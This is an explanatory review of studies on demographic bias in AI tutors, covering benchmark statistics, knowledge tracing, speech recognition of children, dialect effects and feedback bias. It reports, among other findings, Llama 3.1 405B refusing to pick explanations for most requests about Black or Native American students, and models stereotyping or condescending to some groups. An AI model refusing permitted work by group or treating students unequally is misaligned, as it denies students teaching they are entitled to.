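| Largest for one tutor | 0.193 (GPT-5 mini, physics) | 0.184 (GPT-5 mini, physics) | 0.281 (DeepSeek-R1, physics) | 0.216 (DeepSeek-R1, physics) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income, which is true of the largest single results. But the average gap for immigration (0.097) was slightly smaller than the one for income (0.102), so only first language stands out on average, and only slightly.

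### How much of this could be chance?

An average of absolute effects is above zero even when a tutor has no bias. Suppose the two conversations on each question differ only because language models vary their wording. Each difference is then equally likely to favour either group, so r is slightly above zero in some tests and slightly below in others. Averaging the signed values would bring the result towards zero, but removing the signs first makes every chance difference positive, so the average stays above zero however many results it includes.

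This noise floor depends on n, the number of questions on which the two conversations got different scores. If the signs of the differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the standard deviation of r is √(2(2n + 1) / (3n(n + 1))). The average distance of r from zero is about 0.8 times that, or roughly 0.92/√n. The floor is about 0.09 for 100 such questions and about 0.13 for 50.

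If all 500 physics questions produced different scores, the floor would be only 0.04. But ties must be common, because each score is a share of at most ten turns, and two of the measures apply only when the student has just made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many pairs were tied. If about 100 pairs differed on a typical measure, chance alone would account for most of the averages in the table.

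GPT-5 mini discussed only 30% of the questions, so its noise floor should be about 1.8 times as high as the other tutors'. Its average gap was 0.115, 1.7 times Llama's 0.067, so the smaller sample could explain the whole difference between them. Sample size can't explain why DeepSeek-R1, which discussed every question, also averaged 0.115. The study's finding that more capable tutors are no fairer may be right, but the comparison with GPT-5 mini adds little support for it.

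The paper describes its confidence intervals as bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating the effect each time. Such intervals normally get narrower as the number of questions grows, but the printed ones extend 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of the effect on either side, up to a maximum of 0.28, whether the tutor discussed 907 questions or 150. The study records a "fairness violation" when an interval excludes zero, which under this pattern happens whenever an effect exceeds about 0.17. By that rule, 56 of the 300 effects in the main condition are violations, including 21 of the 75 for first language. The paper gives no reason for the pattern, and until someone explains or corrects it, the intervals can't show which effects are real and which are noise.

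A few effects are probably too large to be chance. In physics, the effect of first language on how DeepSeek-R1 responded to mistakes was −0.63. With 100 differing pairs, that would be more than five standard deviations from zero. The study did not measure the noise directly, which it could have done by rerunning the same prompt or using an irrelevant label such as "left-handed".

### Which group got the better teaching?

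Removing the signs from the effects also hides which group benefited. The 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1 in physics averages the sizes of five effects: −0.63 for responding to mistakes, +0.23 for setting smaller steps, +0.24 for leaving a specific task, −0.16 for gentle wording and −0.14 for giving away answers. One group got more responses to its mistakes, and the other got more guided steps. In chemistry, the effects for steps and tasks changed sign (−0.19 and −0.18), so the group that got more of this guidance in physics got less in chemistry. Some gender effects also reversed, such as Qwen's effect on gentle wording, which was −0.51 in physics and +0.25 in chemistry.

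The tables don't show which group a plus sign favours. If it favours the group that the paper lists first, which for language is English speakers, then DeepSeek-R1 caught physics mistakes more often for students with another first language but served them less well on guided steps. That reading of the labels is a guess, and the published results don't support a claim that any group was taught less well overall.

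The same uncertainty affects the comparison between Qwen and TutorRL. After training for good teaching, the gap in gentle wording in physics fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in responding to mistakes in mathematics rose from 0.102 to 0.165. The gap for first language rose in all three subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training moved bias around rather than removing it. The average gap fell slightly, from 0.113 to 0.095. Two noisy measurements of the same model might show shifts of this size, so it isn't clear that the training changed the gaps, though it certainly did not bring them close to zero.

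### Names and mismatched genders

In a second condition, the tutor was given only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon). The average gap was about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. The largest gap was 0.205, for Llama in physics, between names that differed in both gender and ethnicity, although Llama had the smallest gaps with stated labels.

Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that names alone can trigger substantial disparities, but there are reasons for doubt. Each group had a single name, so a response to "Michael" can't be separated from a response to boys with Western names. Wei is a Chinese name and Ji-Yoon a Korean one, so that pair differs in more than gender. In physics, the names also produced a slightly larger average gap than the stated labels (0.142 compared with 0.125). A name is usually a weaker cue than a label, as it was in the tests of essay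 feedback, which suggests that much of the physics figure is noise.

A third condition specified the student's gender in the prompts for both the student model and the tutor, and sometimes the two prompts conflicted. The matched comparison was between conversations in which both prompts described the student as female and conversations in which both described the student as male. The mismatched comparison was between conversations in which a female student was described to the tutor as male and conversations in which a male student was described as female. The mismatched gap was larger in 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen in mathematics, it was 0.24, compared with a matched gap of 0.07. Zhao and colleagues infer that the tutor's handling of the gender label is a major source of bias.

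This inference goes further than the comparison allows. Suppose having the student model play a girl instead of a boy changes a score by s, and putting "female" instead of "male" in the tutor's prompt changes it by t. If the two effects add up, the matched gap is s + t and the mismatched gap is s − t. The mismatched gap is larger whenever s and t have opposite signs, even if the tutor's effect is small. With s = 0.10 and t = −0.04, the gaps are 0.06 and 0.14, although the student's effect is larger than the tutor's. Isolating the tutor's effect requires holding the student's gender constant and changing only the tutor's prompt. The study's design includes those conversations, but the published tables don't report that comparison.

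### Explanations matched to a label

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* tested how difficult an explanation a model gives when given only one fact about the student, which is a simpler setting than a conversation. The study used 27 labels covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. It tested nine models, all since superseded, and ran the full set of experiments on three of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B).

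In the ranking task, the model was given explanations of the same topic at three or five levels of difficulty, in random order, and picked one for "a low-income student" or another labelled student. The explanations included news articles rewritten for English learners, competition mathematics problems and material based on videos of experts explaining a subject to listeners ranging from a child to a fellow expert. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation of one of 207 topics, and the researchers estimated the explanation's American school grade level from the length of its words and sentences.

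The study sums up the results in two bias scores. For each label s, let F(s) be the average difficulty that the model chose or wrote. The researchers standardise it within its category, such as income:

Z(s) = (F(s) − mean of F in the category) / (standard deviation of F in the category)

Mean absolute bias is the average of |Z(s)| over the labels in the category. Maximum difference bias is the largest Z(s) minus the smallest. Income had the highest mean absolute bias, and income and disability had the highest maximum difference bias.

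If the researchers applied the standardisation as printed, the bias scores don't reflect the size of the gaps between groups. Suppose a model gives low-, middle- and high-income students explanations at average levels of 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation is 0.82, so the values of Z are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The mean absolute bias is 0.82 and the maximum difference is 2.45. Now suppose the averages are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, a difference that hardly matters. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the gaps, so both scores are unchanged. A category with only two unequal labels would always have a mean absolute bias of 1 and a maximum difference of 2. The researchers may instead have divided by the spread of individual choices, which would preserve the size of a gap, but the formula doesn't show this, so the ranking of categories by bias is less informative than it looks.

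Other results don't depend on the scores. A separate statistical test found differences between labels in every category, though the results for national origin were sometimes weaker. When picking news articles, GPT-4o gave female students easier versions than male students, but gave physically disabled and neurodivergent students harder versions than able-bodied and neurotypical ones. When writing their own explanations, all three main models followed the usual stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. Explanations that are too hard can harm learning as much as ones that are too easy, so the harder articles could also disadvantage physically disabled and neurodivergent students.

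GPT-4o also changed the content of its explanations with the student's income and ethnicity. It explained exchange rates to a low-income student as friends trading apples and oranges, but treated a high-income student as someone who might be involved in international business or investments. It suggested that a Hispanic student might have personal connections to border security, and did not suggest this for any other ethnic group.

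The low score for race leaves out what may be the study's clearest case of unequal treatment, because the researchers removed refusals before calculating the scores. In the ranking task, Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose any explanation for more than 90% of the requests about Black or Native American students, but for fewer than 20% of those about any other group. A tutor that refuses to teach a student does more harm than one that gives them a slightly easy text.

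### Why income matters more in one study than the other

Income was the leading source of bias in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* but ranked behind first language in EduFair-Bench. The instructions probably account for part of the difference. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* told models to choose "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic", but gave them only the label. The models seem to have guessed ability from income, because the results for the three income levels closely followed those for "beginner", "average" and "expert" in nearly all the experiments. A tutor in EduFair-Bench had less need to guess, because it could read the student's replies, which showed that the student was struggling regardless of the label.

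The two studies also measured different things. If a tutor used shorter words for a low-income student but still responded to every mistake and set the same steps, only *LLMs are Biased Teachers* would detect a difference. One study had no label for first language and the other had none for disability, so "largest" refers to a different set of labels in each.

If guessing explains the bias by income, the bias should be greatest when a student first uses a tutor and fade as the tutor gathers evidence of what the student can do. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* compares its own set-up to a first meeting and says a model might correct itself later. Nobody seems to have tested this over repeated sessions. Even if the bias fades, some of the harm could remain, because a student who starts on material that is too easy has fewer chances to show what they know.

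### One product on several models

Most schools buy a finished product that adds its own instructions and safeguards to a model. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied one such tutor in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. It appears to be LiveHint AI, which guides students through the mathematics exercises of the American publisher Carnegie Learning. The company's director of AI engineering described the work in *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), a guest post for Digital Promise, which certifies education software.

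The researchers sent the tutor messages from simulated students and varied the cues in them. Some messages stated an identity, such as "I am Spanish". Others changed American English to Indian English or added typos and slang. The tutor's behaviour depended on the underlying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was more likely to switch to Spanish when the student claimed to be Spanish. It was also more likely to use simpler language and add explanations when a message contained typos or slang.

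The post gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear, and it comes from a company with an interest in how its product looks. The behaviour is plausible, though. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* also reports that all the models it tested often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, even though the prompt was in English and every other group got answers in English. Simpler language may suit a student who is struggling to write, but it would not suit a confident mathematician typing quickly on a phone.

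Switching languages may also lower the quality of the tutoring. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested popular models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech on four tasks: identifying misconceptions, giving feedback, tutoring interactively and grading translations. The models did reasonably well in most of the languages but often worse than in English, and they tended to do worse in languages with less training data. This is unequal quality rather than unequal treatment. Spanish was not tested, but it has far more training data than Telugu, so the loss of quality there may be small. If a tutor automatically switches to a less common language, a student who speaks it may find the conversation easier but get worse tutoring.

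### Can a simulated student stand in for a real one?

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using 382 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics questions. At each point in a chat, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far, had it generate the student's next message, and compared that message with what the student had actually written.

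Models that were only instructed to act like a student imitated real students poorly. When the real student had made an error, they made the same one just 1–3% of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 matched the error only 19% of the time. Smaller models trained on real chats reached 5–8% without a summary. The instructed models also answered correctly too often and rarely went off topic. Their messages were too long. For example, where a real student typed "yes", a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Real students averaged about four words per message, while one of the instructed versions averaged eleven.

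Matching a student's exact error is a demanding test, because a real student might make a different mistake if put in the same situation again. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. More worryingly, none of the methods adapted well to individuals. Some real students were terse, some talkative and some consistently helpless, but each model wrote much the same messages whichever student it was simulating.

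EduFair-Bench simulates its student through instructions alone, the weaker of the two approaches. The instructions include making frequent mistakes, which may keep the student from giving too many correct answers, although Scarlatos and colleagues did not test that prompt. An unrealistic student does not invalidate a paired audit, because both conversations use the same one. But the size of the gap, and perhaps its direction, may depend on the kind of student.

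The problem is clearest with first language. EduFair-Bench gives the simulated student the same instructions whether or not their first language is English, so nothing in the instructions makes the student's writing differ. A real English learner may use short sentences, mix languages or misread a question. The tutor would then respond to both the writing and the label, and the two effects could reinforce each other or cancel out. The simulated student is also always weak and unmotivated, so the benchmark can't detect a tutor that underestimates capable students from one group.

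Zhao and colleagues defend simulation partly because an experiment designed to provoke biased teaching could harm real children. Researchers could also avoid that harm by giving a tutor the opening of a real recorded conversation, changing only the label and comparing what it writes next. No child would receive the biased reply, and the student's mistakes and wording would be real. This method works for only one reply, because the recording contains only the student's answer to the original tutor.

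## How can a system be unfair to a group it is never told about?

Most of the tests described so far put a label or a name in the prompt, but a system that receives neither can still serve some groups worse. A practice program may misestimate what students know, a speech recogniser may mistranscribe what they say, and a language model may infer who they are from how they write. A tutor that waits for questions may give the most help to students who already ask good ones. The evidence comes from student records, simulations, speech tests and one classroom study. Nearly all of it concerns the quality of the service, and very little shows whether students trust the system less or stop using it.

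### How knowledge tracing works

Adaptive practice programs commonly use knowledge tracing to decide when a student has practised enough. The standard version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats a skill as either known or not known, and keeps a running probability, P, that the student knows it. Besides a starting value for P, it needs three numbers for each skill:

- the guess rate G, the chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the skill
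- the slip rate S, the chance of a wrong answer from a student who does
- the learning rate T, the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it during one task

Developers usually estimate these numbers from the records of past students. After a wrong answer, the program replaces P with

P′ = P × S / [P × S + (1 − P) × (1 − G)]

The top line is the chance that the student knows the skill and slipped. The bottom line adds the chance that the student doesn't know it and failed to guess. After a right answer, the formula is

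P′ = P × (1 − S) / [P × (1 − S) + (1 − P) × G]

The program then accounts for learning during the task, so P for the next task starts at P′ + (1 − P′) × T. Some versions, such as the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), also include a chance of forgetting. Practice on the skill stops when P passes a threshold, typically 0.95.

### A child whom the tutor mishears

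Beck and Sison (2004), in *Using knowledge tracing to measure student reading proficiencies*, fed a speech recogniser's output into knowledge tracing to estimate students' grasp of 80 links between letters and sounds, such as "ch" sounding like K in "chemistry". The invented reading tutor for seven-year-olds could work the same way.

Suppose the tutor starts a child at P = 0.5, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, values that fit most of the class. The child reads a word and the tutor marks it wrong. The new estimate of P is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

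Now suppose that the child has an accent the recogniser handles badly. She slips as rarely as her classmates, but the recogniser also rejects about 22% of the words she reads correctly, so the tutor marks her wrong 30% of the time when she knows a skill. Using 0.3 as the slip rate, the estimated probability that she knows the skill after one wrong mark should be 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or 0.27. The tutor's estimate is less than half that, because it treats the wrong mark as stronger evidence than it is.

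The effect on practice is easier to follow in odds, leaving out the learning step for simplicity. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the child knows the skill by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and each wrong answer divides them by 8 (0.8/0.1). The threshold of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. A child who starts at even odds passes it with two right answers in a row, but needs four in a row after one wrong answer.

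A child who already knows the skill will need an average of 2.8 tasks to pass if the tutor recognises her speech correctly, but 7.9 if it mishears her. The misheard child therefore does about five extra tasks on a skill she already has.

Correcting the slip rate to 0.3 would bring her average down only to 6.2. A wrong answer would then count less against her, but a right answer would also count less in her favour, because the tutor's marks are less informative about her. Most of the needless repetition comes from the mishearing itself and would remain even with a better setting for her group.

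### When the program stops too early

The fairness argument about knowledge tracing goes back to *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019), whose main example shows the opposite pattern. The paper builds on a remark by Corbett and Anderson, who introduced the technique in the 1990s. They had noticed that a model fitted to all students gave above-average students more practice than they needed and below-average students too little.

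Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, with a learning rate of 0.05 per task, and fast learners, with a rate of 0.3. They fitted one model to an even mixture of the two, which gave a learning rate of about 0.1, and used it to determine when 5,000 students of each kind had mastered a skill. When practice ended, 5.5% of the slow learners had not learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. The model overestimated how quickly slow learners learn, so a few lucky guesses were enough to end their practice.

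Simpler rules left a larger gap between slow and fast learners or assigned more unnecessary practice. Stopping after three right answers in a row left 10.3% of slow learners without the skill, compared with 0.9% of fast learners. Requiring five in a row nearly closed the gap but gave both groups about ten unnecessary tasks. Giving everyone the same amount of practice took about 46 unnecessary tasks per student to get the gap as low as knowledge tracing did.

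Doroudi and Brunskill warn that even a small gap, such as 5 points on one skill, could build up because later material depends on earlier material. If missing one skill were independent of missing another, 43% of slow learners would lack at least one of ten skills, compared with 3% of fast learners.

The misheard child and the slow learner fare differently because the program gets a different number wrong for each. A program that underestimates the slip rate makes students repeat what they know, and one that overestimates a group's learning rate stops practice too early. A real group could suffer from both errors. "Slow learners" are not a demographic group, and although Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that poverty or gaps in earlier teaching might slow students down, their simulation doesn't test this.

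### What real student records show

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues examined records of 8,549 students who used MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics program. They had no demographic data. Instead, they used an existing model that estimates reading ability from a student's first few interactions with the program, including attempts and requests for hints, and counted the lowest quarter as "emerging readers".

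In 2021–22, emerging readers got 68.7% of first answers right, and the knowledge-tracing model predicted 70.8%. The other students got 77.6% right, and the model predicted 75.2%. It overestimated emerging readers and underestimated the others, much as Corbett and Anderson had described. The errors were small, and they were smaller the next year.

The gap between the groups was much larger on some individual skills. The model's predictions were 26 percentage points lower for emerging readers on applying exponents, but the difference was under one point on geometric transformations. These figures compare only the predictions, so part of the 26-point gap may reflect real differences in the students' answers.

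Even a perfectly accurate prediction could lead to the wrong teaching. A student who understands exponents but can't read the question will get it wrong, and a good model will predict that. The program will then set more practice on exponents, when the student needs help with reading. Stinar and colleagues propose treating reading as a separate skill inside the mathematics model, which seems sensible. In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) argue more generally that a model can look fair in its predictions and still produce unequal teaching. They define an equitable tutor as one that teaches every student all the skills in the fewest possible tasks, and propose a version of knowledge tracing that estimates each student's learning rate during tutoring.

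Many newer systems replace the formulas above with neural networks that predict the next answer directly from the student's history. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four such networks on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi. One measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. All four networks scored 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for pupils who qualified for free school meals or related funding, although the networks had no information about income.

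The cause is uncertain. The poorer pupils had fewer answers on record (an average of 148 each in the test data, compared with 180 for the other pupils), which may have given the networks less information about each of them. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* treats unequal accuracy between new and established learners as a fairness problem in its own right.

Gender made almost no difference on Eedi. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found much the same on Eedi data with models that withhold their least certain predictions. The models withheld 19–22% of predictions in each group (girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender). But Dang and colleagues found less accurate predictions for women in a second dataset, from Britain's Open University. The difference was significant when the mark that counted as a correct answer was set at 40 or 70 out of 100, but not at 60.

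Dang and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate network was also the most biased. Both its extra accuracy and its wider gap came from a component that learns how difficult each question is. Its predictions for poorer pupils were still very probably better than the next best network's, because its overall accuracy was about 4 points higher and its gap only half a point wider. Whether it counts as less fair depends on whether the size of the gap matters more than how accurate the predictions are for poorer pupils.

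### How well speech recognisers hear children

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) defines it as the number of words the recogniser substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the total number of words. General-purpose recognisers were trained mostly on adult speech, and they make many more errors on children's speech.

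Speech recognisers that haven't been further trained on children's speech are too inaccurate for screening young children's reading, according to *KIRA* (2026), whose developers gave their own models this training. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) cites word error rates between 9% and 43% on Dutch children's speech for Whisper, a widely used OpenAI recogniser, without such training.

Poor recognition of children's speech in general affects every user of a children's tutor, so gaps between users come from differences among the children, starting with age. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a reading app in Bambara, a language of Mali. Further training cut the word error rate for children under 10 from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older children. Teachers and pupils liked the app in school trials in Bamako, but all the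 readers were 10 or older, so the trials left out the children whose speech the app recognised least accurately.

Disability can affect speech recognition even more. According to the paper on voice-controlled Scratch, up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have slurred or slow speech, which can reduce recognition accuracy to 50–60%. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found more errors for children with more severe autism symptoms.

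*Lost in Transcription* (2026) cites consistent findings, across many languages, that speech recognition makes more errors with some regional accents and dialects. Its own experiment found that errors in subtitles lowered people's ratings of the speaker, so errors in a tutor's transcripts could lower teachers' opinions of a student. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) measures Whisper's errors on second-language speakers separately for each accent group and trains the model to reduce the differences. Such studies mostly concern adults or general speech, so the size of the accent gap in children's reading tutors is unclear.

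A recogniser's word error rate can differ from the share of correctly read words that a tutor marks wrong, because the tutor knows which text the child is reading and can lean towards accepting the expected word. Fewer correct words are then marked wrong, but more real mistakes get through. If the two rates were equal, the 9% to 43% reported for Whisper with Dutch children would raise the slip rate in the worked case from 0.1 to between 0.18 and 0.49. Current recognisers could therefore easily cause as much repetition as in that example, though nobody seems to have measured it in a product.

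### When the writing gives the student away

A typed message can be in a dialect, and a language model may handle it worse because it understands the dialect less well or because it draws conclusions about the writer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) points to a possible cause of the poorer understanding. The filters that remove harmful text from training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities.

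Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by asking it equivalent questions in different dialects. It gave worse answers to questions in minoritised English dialects, and typos widened the difference. Tutors, like shopping assistants, must work out what a person means from a short message. The closest test of a tutor is the LiveHint AI test described earlier, which included Indian English, typos and slang but has no published error rates.

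Harvey and colleagues review two studies that give evidence that models judge the writer. In one, Hofmann and colleagues gave five language models, up to GPT-4, pairs of tweets in African American English and "standard" American English, and asked them to describe the writers. Although the models were not told anyone's race, they linked the African American English tweets with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality.

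Harvey and colleagues object that the paired tweets differed in more than dialect. The workers who rewrote them in standard English also corrected punctuation, removed emoticons and often dropped swear words, so rudeness or informality may have caused some of the models' negative responses. These edits weaken the result but probably don't explain all of it. Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the replies. The raters found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the minoritised varieties. It is hard to see why failing to understand a message would make a reply condescending, though it might make the reply irrelevant.

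All these models are old, but Delikoura and colleagues treat links between dialects or names and personal traits as an established property of LLMs. If a tutor's reply depended on a guess about the student based on these links, that would be unequal treatment even without a label for the student's group. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from unequal quality, because changing the dialect changes both the text the model has to understand and the evidence about who wrote it. Human markers can have the same difficulty. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that markers penalise errors in standardised tests more harshly when the writing has African American English grammar.

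AI tutors can also misread students who mix languages. Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaffolding Breaks*, studied an LLM writing aid called WriteAid in English lessons at a South Korean middle school. Students wrote 42% of their messages in English, 26% in Korean and 32% in a mixture. Most of the tool's errors came from mixed sentences. For example, Korean often omits the subject, which led the model to misread the meaning or produce an ungrammatical English sentence. When one student wrote a sentence in Korean word order, the tool started by asking how to write "many" in English, although the student needed help rearranging the sentence.

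GPT-4o graded the sentences that students built with WriteAid and judged about 82% of them grammatical. For the lowest-scoring students the figure was 86%, so the model's trouble with mixed language did not leave them with less grammatical sentences.

### Tutors that suit students who can ask

Students did differ in how they used the tool and what they retained from it. Myung and colleagues followed 133 students aged 13 and 14 through two writing assignments in 2024, with 14,863 messages in all. At the teacher's request, WriteAid gave hints and small steps rather than answers. Two or three weeks after each assignment, students wrote the essay again without help. The researchers sorted the students into three groups by their marks on the unaided essay.

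| | High scorers | Middle scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages needed per conversation to build a sentence | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Share of messages asking the tool to revise a sentence | 11.9% | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| Expressions of confusion or annoyance per writing session | 3.8 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Sentences built with the tool that students reproduced correctly in the later essay | 65.8% | 37.8% | 14.0% |

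High scorers tended to ask narrow questions, such as how to translate a word or whether a phrase was right, and then wrote the sentence themselves. Low scorers more often asked for all or part of a sentence. They then received a series of hints, and many repeatedly replied "I don't know". In the middle and low groups, 69% of the confusion and annoyance came in the second half of the conversation, possibly because of the failed hints or the end of the lesson.

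The table separates causes less clearly than it appears to. Students who remembered more of their sentences would score higher on the later essay for that reason, so the last row partly follows from how the researchers formed the groups. The shares by type of question come from only 15 students, and there was no class without the tool for comparison. The teacher thought the tool had narrowed the gap in one respect, because many students who used to leave their work unfinished now completed it.

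The classroom observations showed changes that usage records would miss. Four or five of the 26 students took up most of the teacher's attention, as confident students often do, and they kept asking the teacher questions after WriteAid arrived. The quieter students turned to the tool and asked the teacher even less than before. The teacher also found it harder to see which points the class was struggling with. A tool meant to give shy students a place to ask questions may therefore leave them with less human help.

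Asking for help can also count against a student. In the MATHia data, a student gets credit for a skill only by answering correctly on the first attempt without a hint. The model therefore treats a cautious student who checks a hint before answering the same as one who answers incorrectly. With the numbers from the worked case, checking a hint lowers the estimate of mastery from 0.5 to 0.11, while a lucky guess raises it to 0.82. If one group of students has learned to check hints before answering and another has learned to guess, the program will rate the second group higher, even if both groups know the same amount.

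### Why deleting the demographic fields does not help

Developers can't prevent these problems just by storing no information about race, income or language. The tutor that misheard the child never used a demographic field, and neither did the networks on Eedi, the dialect-sensitive chatbot or WriteAid.

As a stronger measure, Dang and colleagues trained a second network alongside each one to guess the student's group from the first network's internal numbers, and penalised the first whenever the guess succeeded. On Eedi, the second network did no better than chance at identifying poorer pupils, yet the gap in accuracy stayed almost the same. The networks could therefore be less accurate for poorer pupils without identifying them as poorer.

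Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, explain why erasing the group can do damage. In their data, groups differed mainly in how much students currently knew, which is also what a tutor needs to know. Removing the traces of the group therefore removes useful information. For a model that can't see the group, they give the smallest possible increase in average squared error from making its predictions equal on average for two groups:

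extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap in the best model's predictions, and R² measures how well the student's record reveals the group, from 0 to 1. With groups of equal size, a gap of 0.10 and an R² of 0.5, the extra error is 0.005. If R² is only 0.1, the extra error rises to 0.025. It is larger when the record reveals less about the group because the model must then distort many individual predictions to shift the two averages.

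The distortion always leads the model to overestimate how often students in the group that is behind will succeed. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that a tutor using these predictions would offer those students less help, set them exercises that are too hard and stop their practice too soon.

The argument depends on the recorded answers fairly reflecting what students know. If a faulty recogniser created the gap, equal predictions might be closer to the truth on average. But they would raise the estimates for every child in the group, including those who can't read the word, and the recogniser would still mark correct words wrong.

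Deleting the fields also makes unfairness harder to find, because nobody can then compare the groups. On Eedi, 71% of students have no record of family income, so Dang and colleagues could check the networks' accuracy by income for only the other 29%.

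## How could unequal feedback weaken trust and effort?

Unequal feedback could weaken a student's trust or effort in at least four ways. The student may miss criticism they needed, take praise as a sign of low expectations, suspect that criticism comes from prejudice, or tire of a tool that keeps misjudging them. The evidence on criticism and praise comes almost entirely from experiments with human teachers and reviewers. Researchers have seen students react to errors in real software, but no experiment seems to have tested whether biased replies from an AI tutor lead students to stop using the tutor in any of these ways.

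### Criticism that never arrives

If an AI tutor doesn't point out that a paragraph lacks evidence, for example, the student leaves the gap in the revised essay and probably repeats it in the next one. The student may not lose trust in the tutor at this stage, because nothing looks wrong, but may lose it later if an exam marker criticises what the tutor praised.

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to Minorities*, showed that people soften criticism in this way. White undergraduates commented on essays they believed a Black or a White fellow student had written. They criticised the content less when they thought the writer was Black, but their comments on mechanics such as grammar did not differ, and a second study repeated the result. Harber suggests that people hold back on content because such criticism is partly a matter of opinion and can look prejudiced, while they can point to a rule when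 they correct grammar. Language models have no reputation to protect, but those in the essay tests produced a similar pattern for students described as Hispanic or as English learners.

Teachers' feedback can also depend on what they believe a student's race or ethnicity to be. In *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias*, Harber and colleagues (2012) gave White teachers a poorly written essay. There were 113 teachers, according to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*. Teachers who believed the writer was Latino gave overly positive feedback. Those who believed the writer was Black did so only if they had little support from colleagues and administrators.

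In *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays*, Nishen and Kessels (2022) asked 132 German trainee teachers to comment on essays. Half addressed their comments to the student and half only to the researchers. Both groups rated an essay more favourably when its supposed author had a Turkish background, so reluctance to offend the student can't be the whole explanation. This was unexpected because most earlier experiments had found that minority students' work was judged more harshly when the student would not see the judgement. Nishen and Kessels also describe a Canadian study by Croft and Schmader, in which Indigenous and White writers got similar amounts of praise but Indigenous writers got less criticism.

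These experiments did not measure how much students lost by not receiving the missing criticism, but *Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) gives some idea. In that study, 464 students at two American universities wrote an essay for a psychology course and revised it a week later. Some received detailed comments that they believed came from the instructor, some equivalent comments that they believed came from a computer, and some no comments. Among students who didn't see a mark for their first draft, final scores (adjusted for that draft) averaged 82.7 out of 100 with the instructor's comments, 80.9 with the computer's and 74.7 with none. A biased tutor would usually withhold only part of its criticism, so the loss on one essay should be smaller than this six-to-eight-point gap between students with and without comments, but it could recur on every essay.

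### Praise that backfires

If a student thinks praise is more generous than their work deserves, they may conclude that the tutor expects little of them or that it praises everyone. Either way, the praise stops being encouraging, and a student who feels underestimated may also trust the tutor less.

Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) argue in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* that overpraise may confirm the fears of students who already worry about being stereotyped. They cite studies in which positive feedback from White evaluators lowered minority students' self-esteem under some conditions.

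The kind of praise also matters. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes*, describe a 1998 experiment by Mueller and Dweck that praised children for either their intelligence or their effort. After a later failure, the children praised for intelligence enjoyed the task less, gave up sooner and did worse. In a study of 93 fourth- and fifth-graders working on puzzles, Corpus and Lepper (2007) found that praise for the work or the way of working raised girls' motivation after a later failure, while praise for the girl herself lowered it. Praise had little effect on boys. This could matter for AI feedback because the models in the essay tests wrote more personally to girls.

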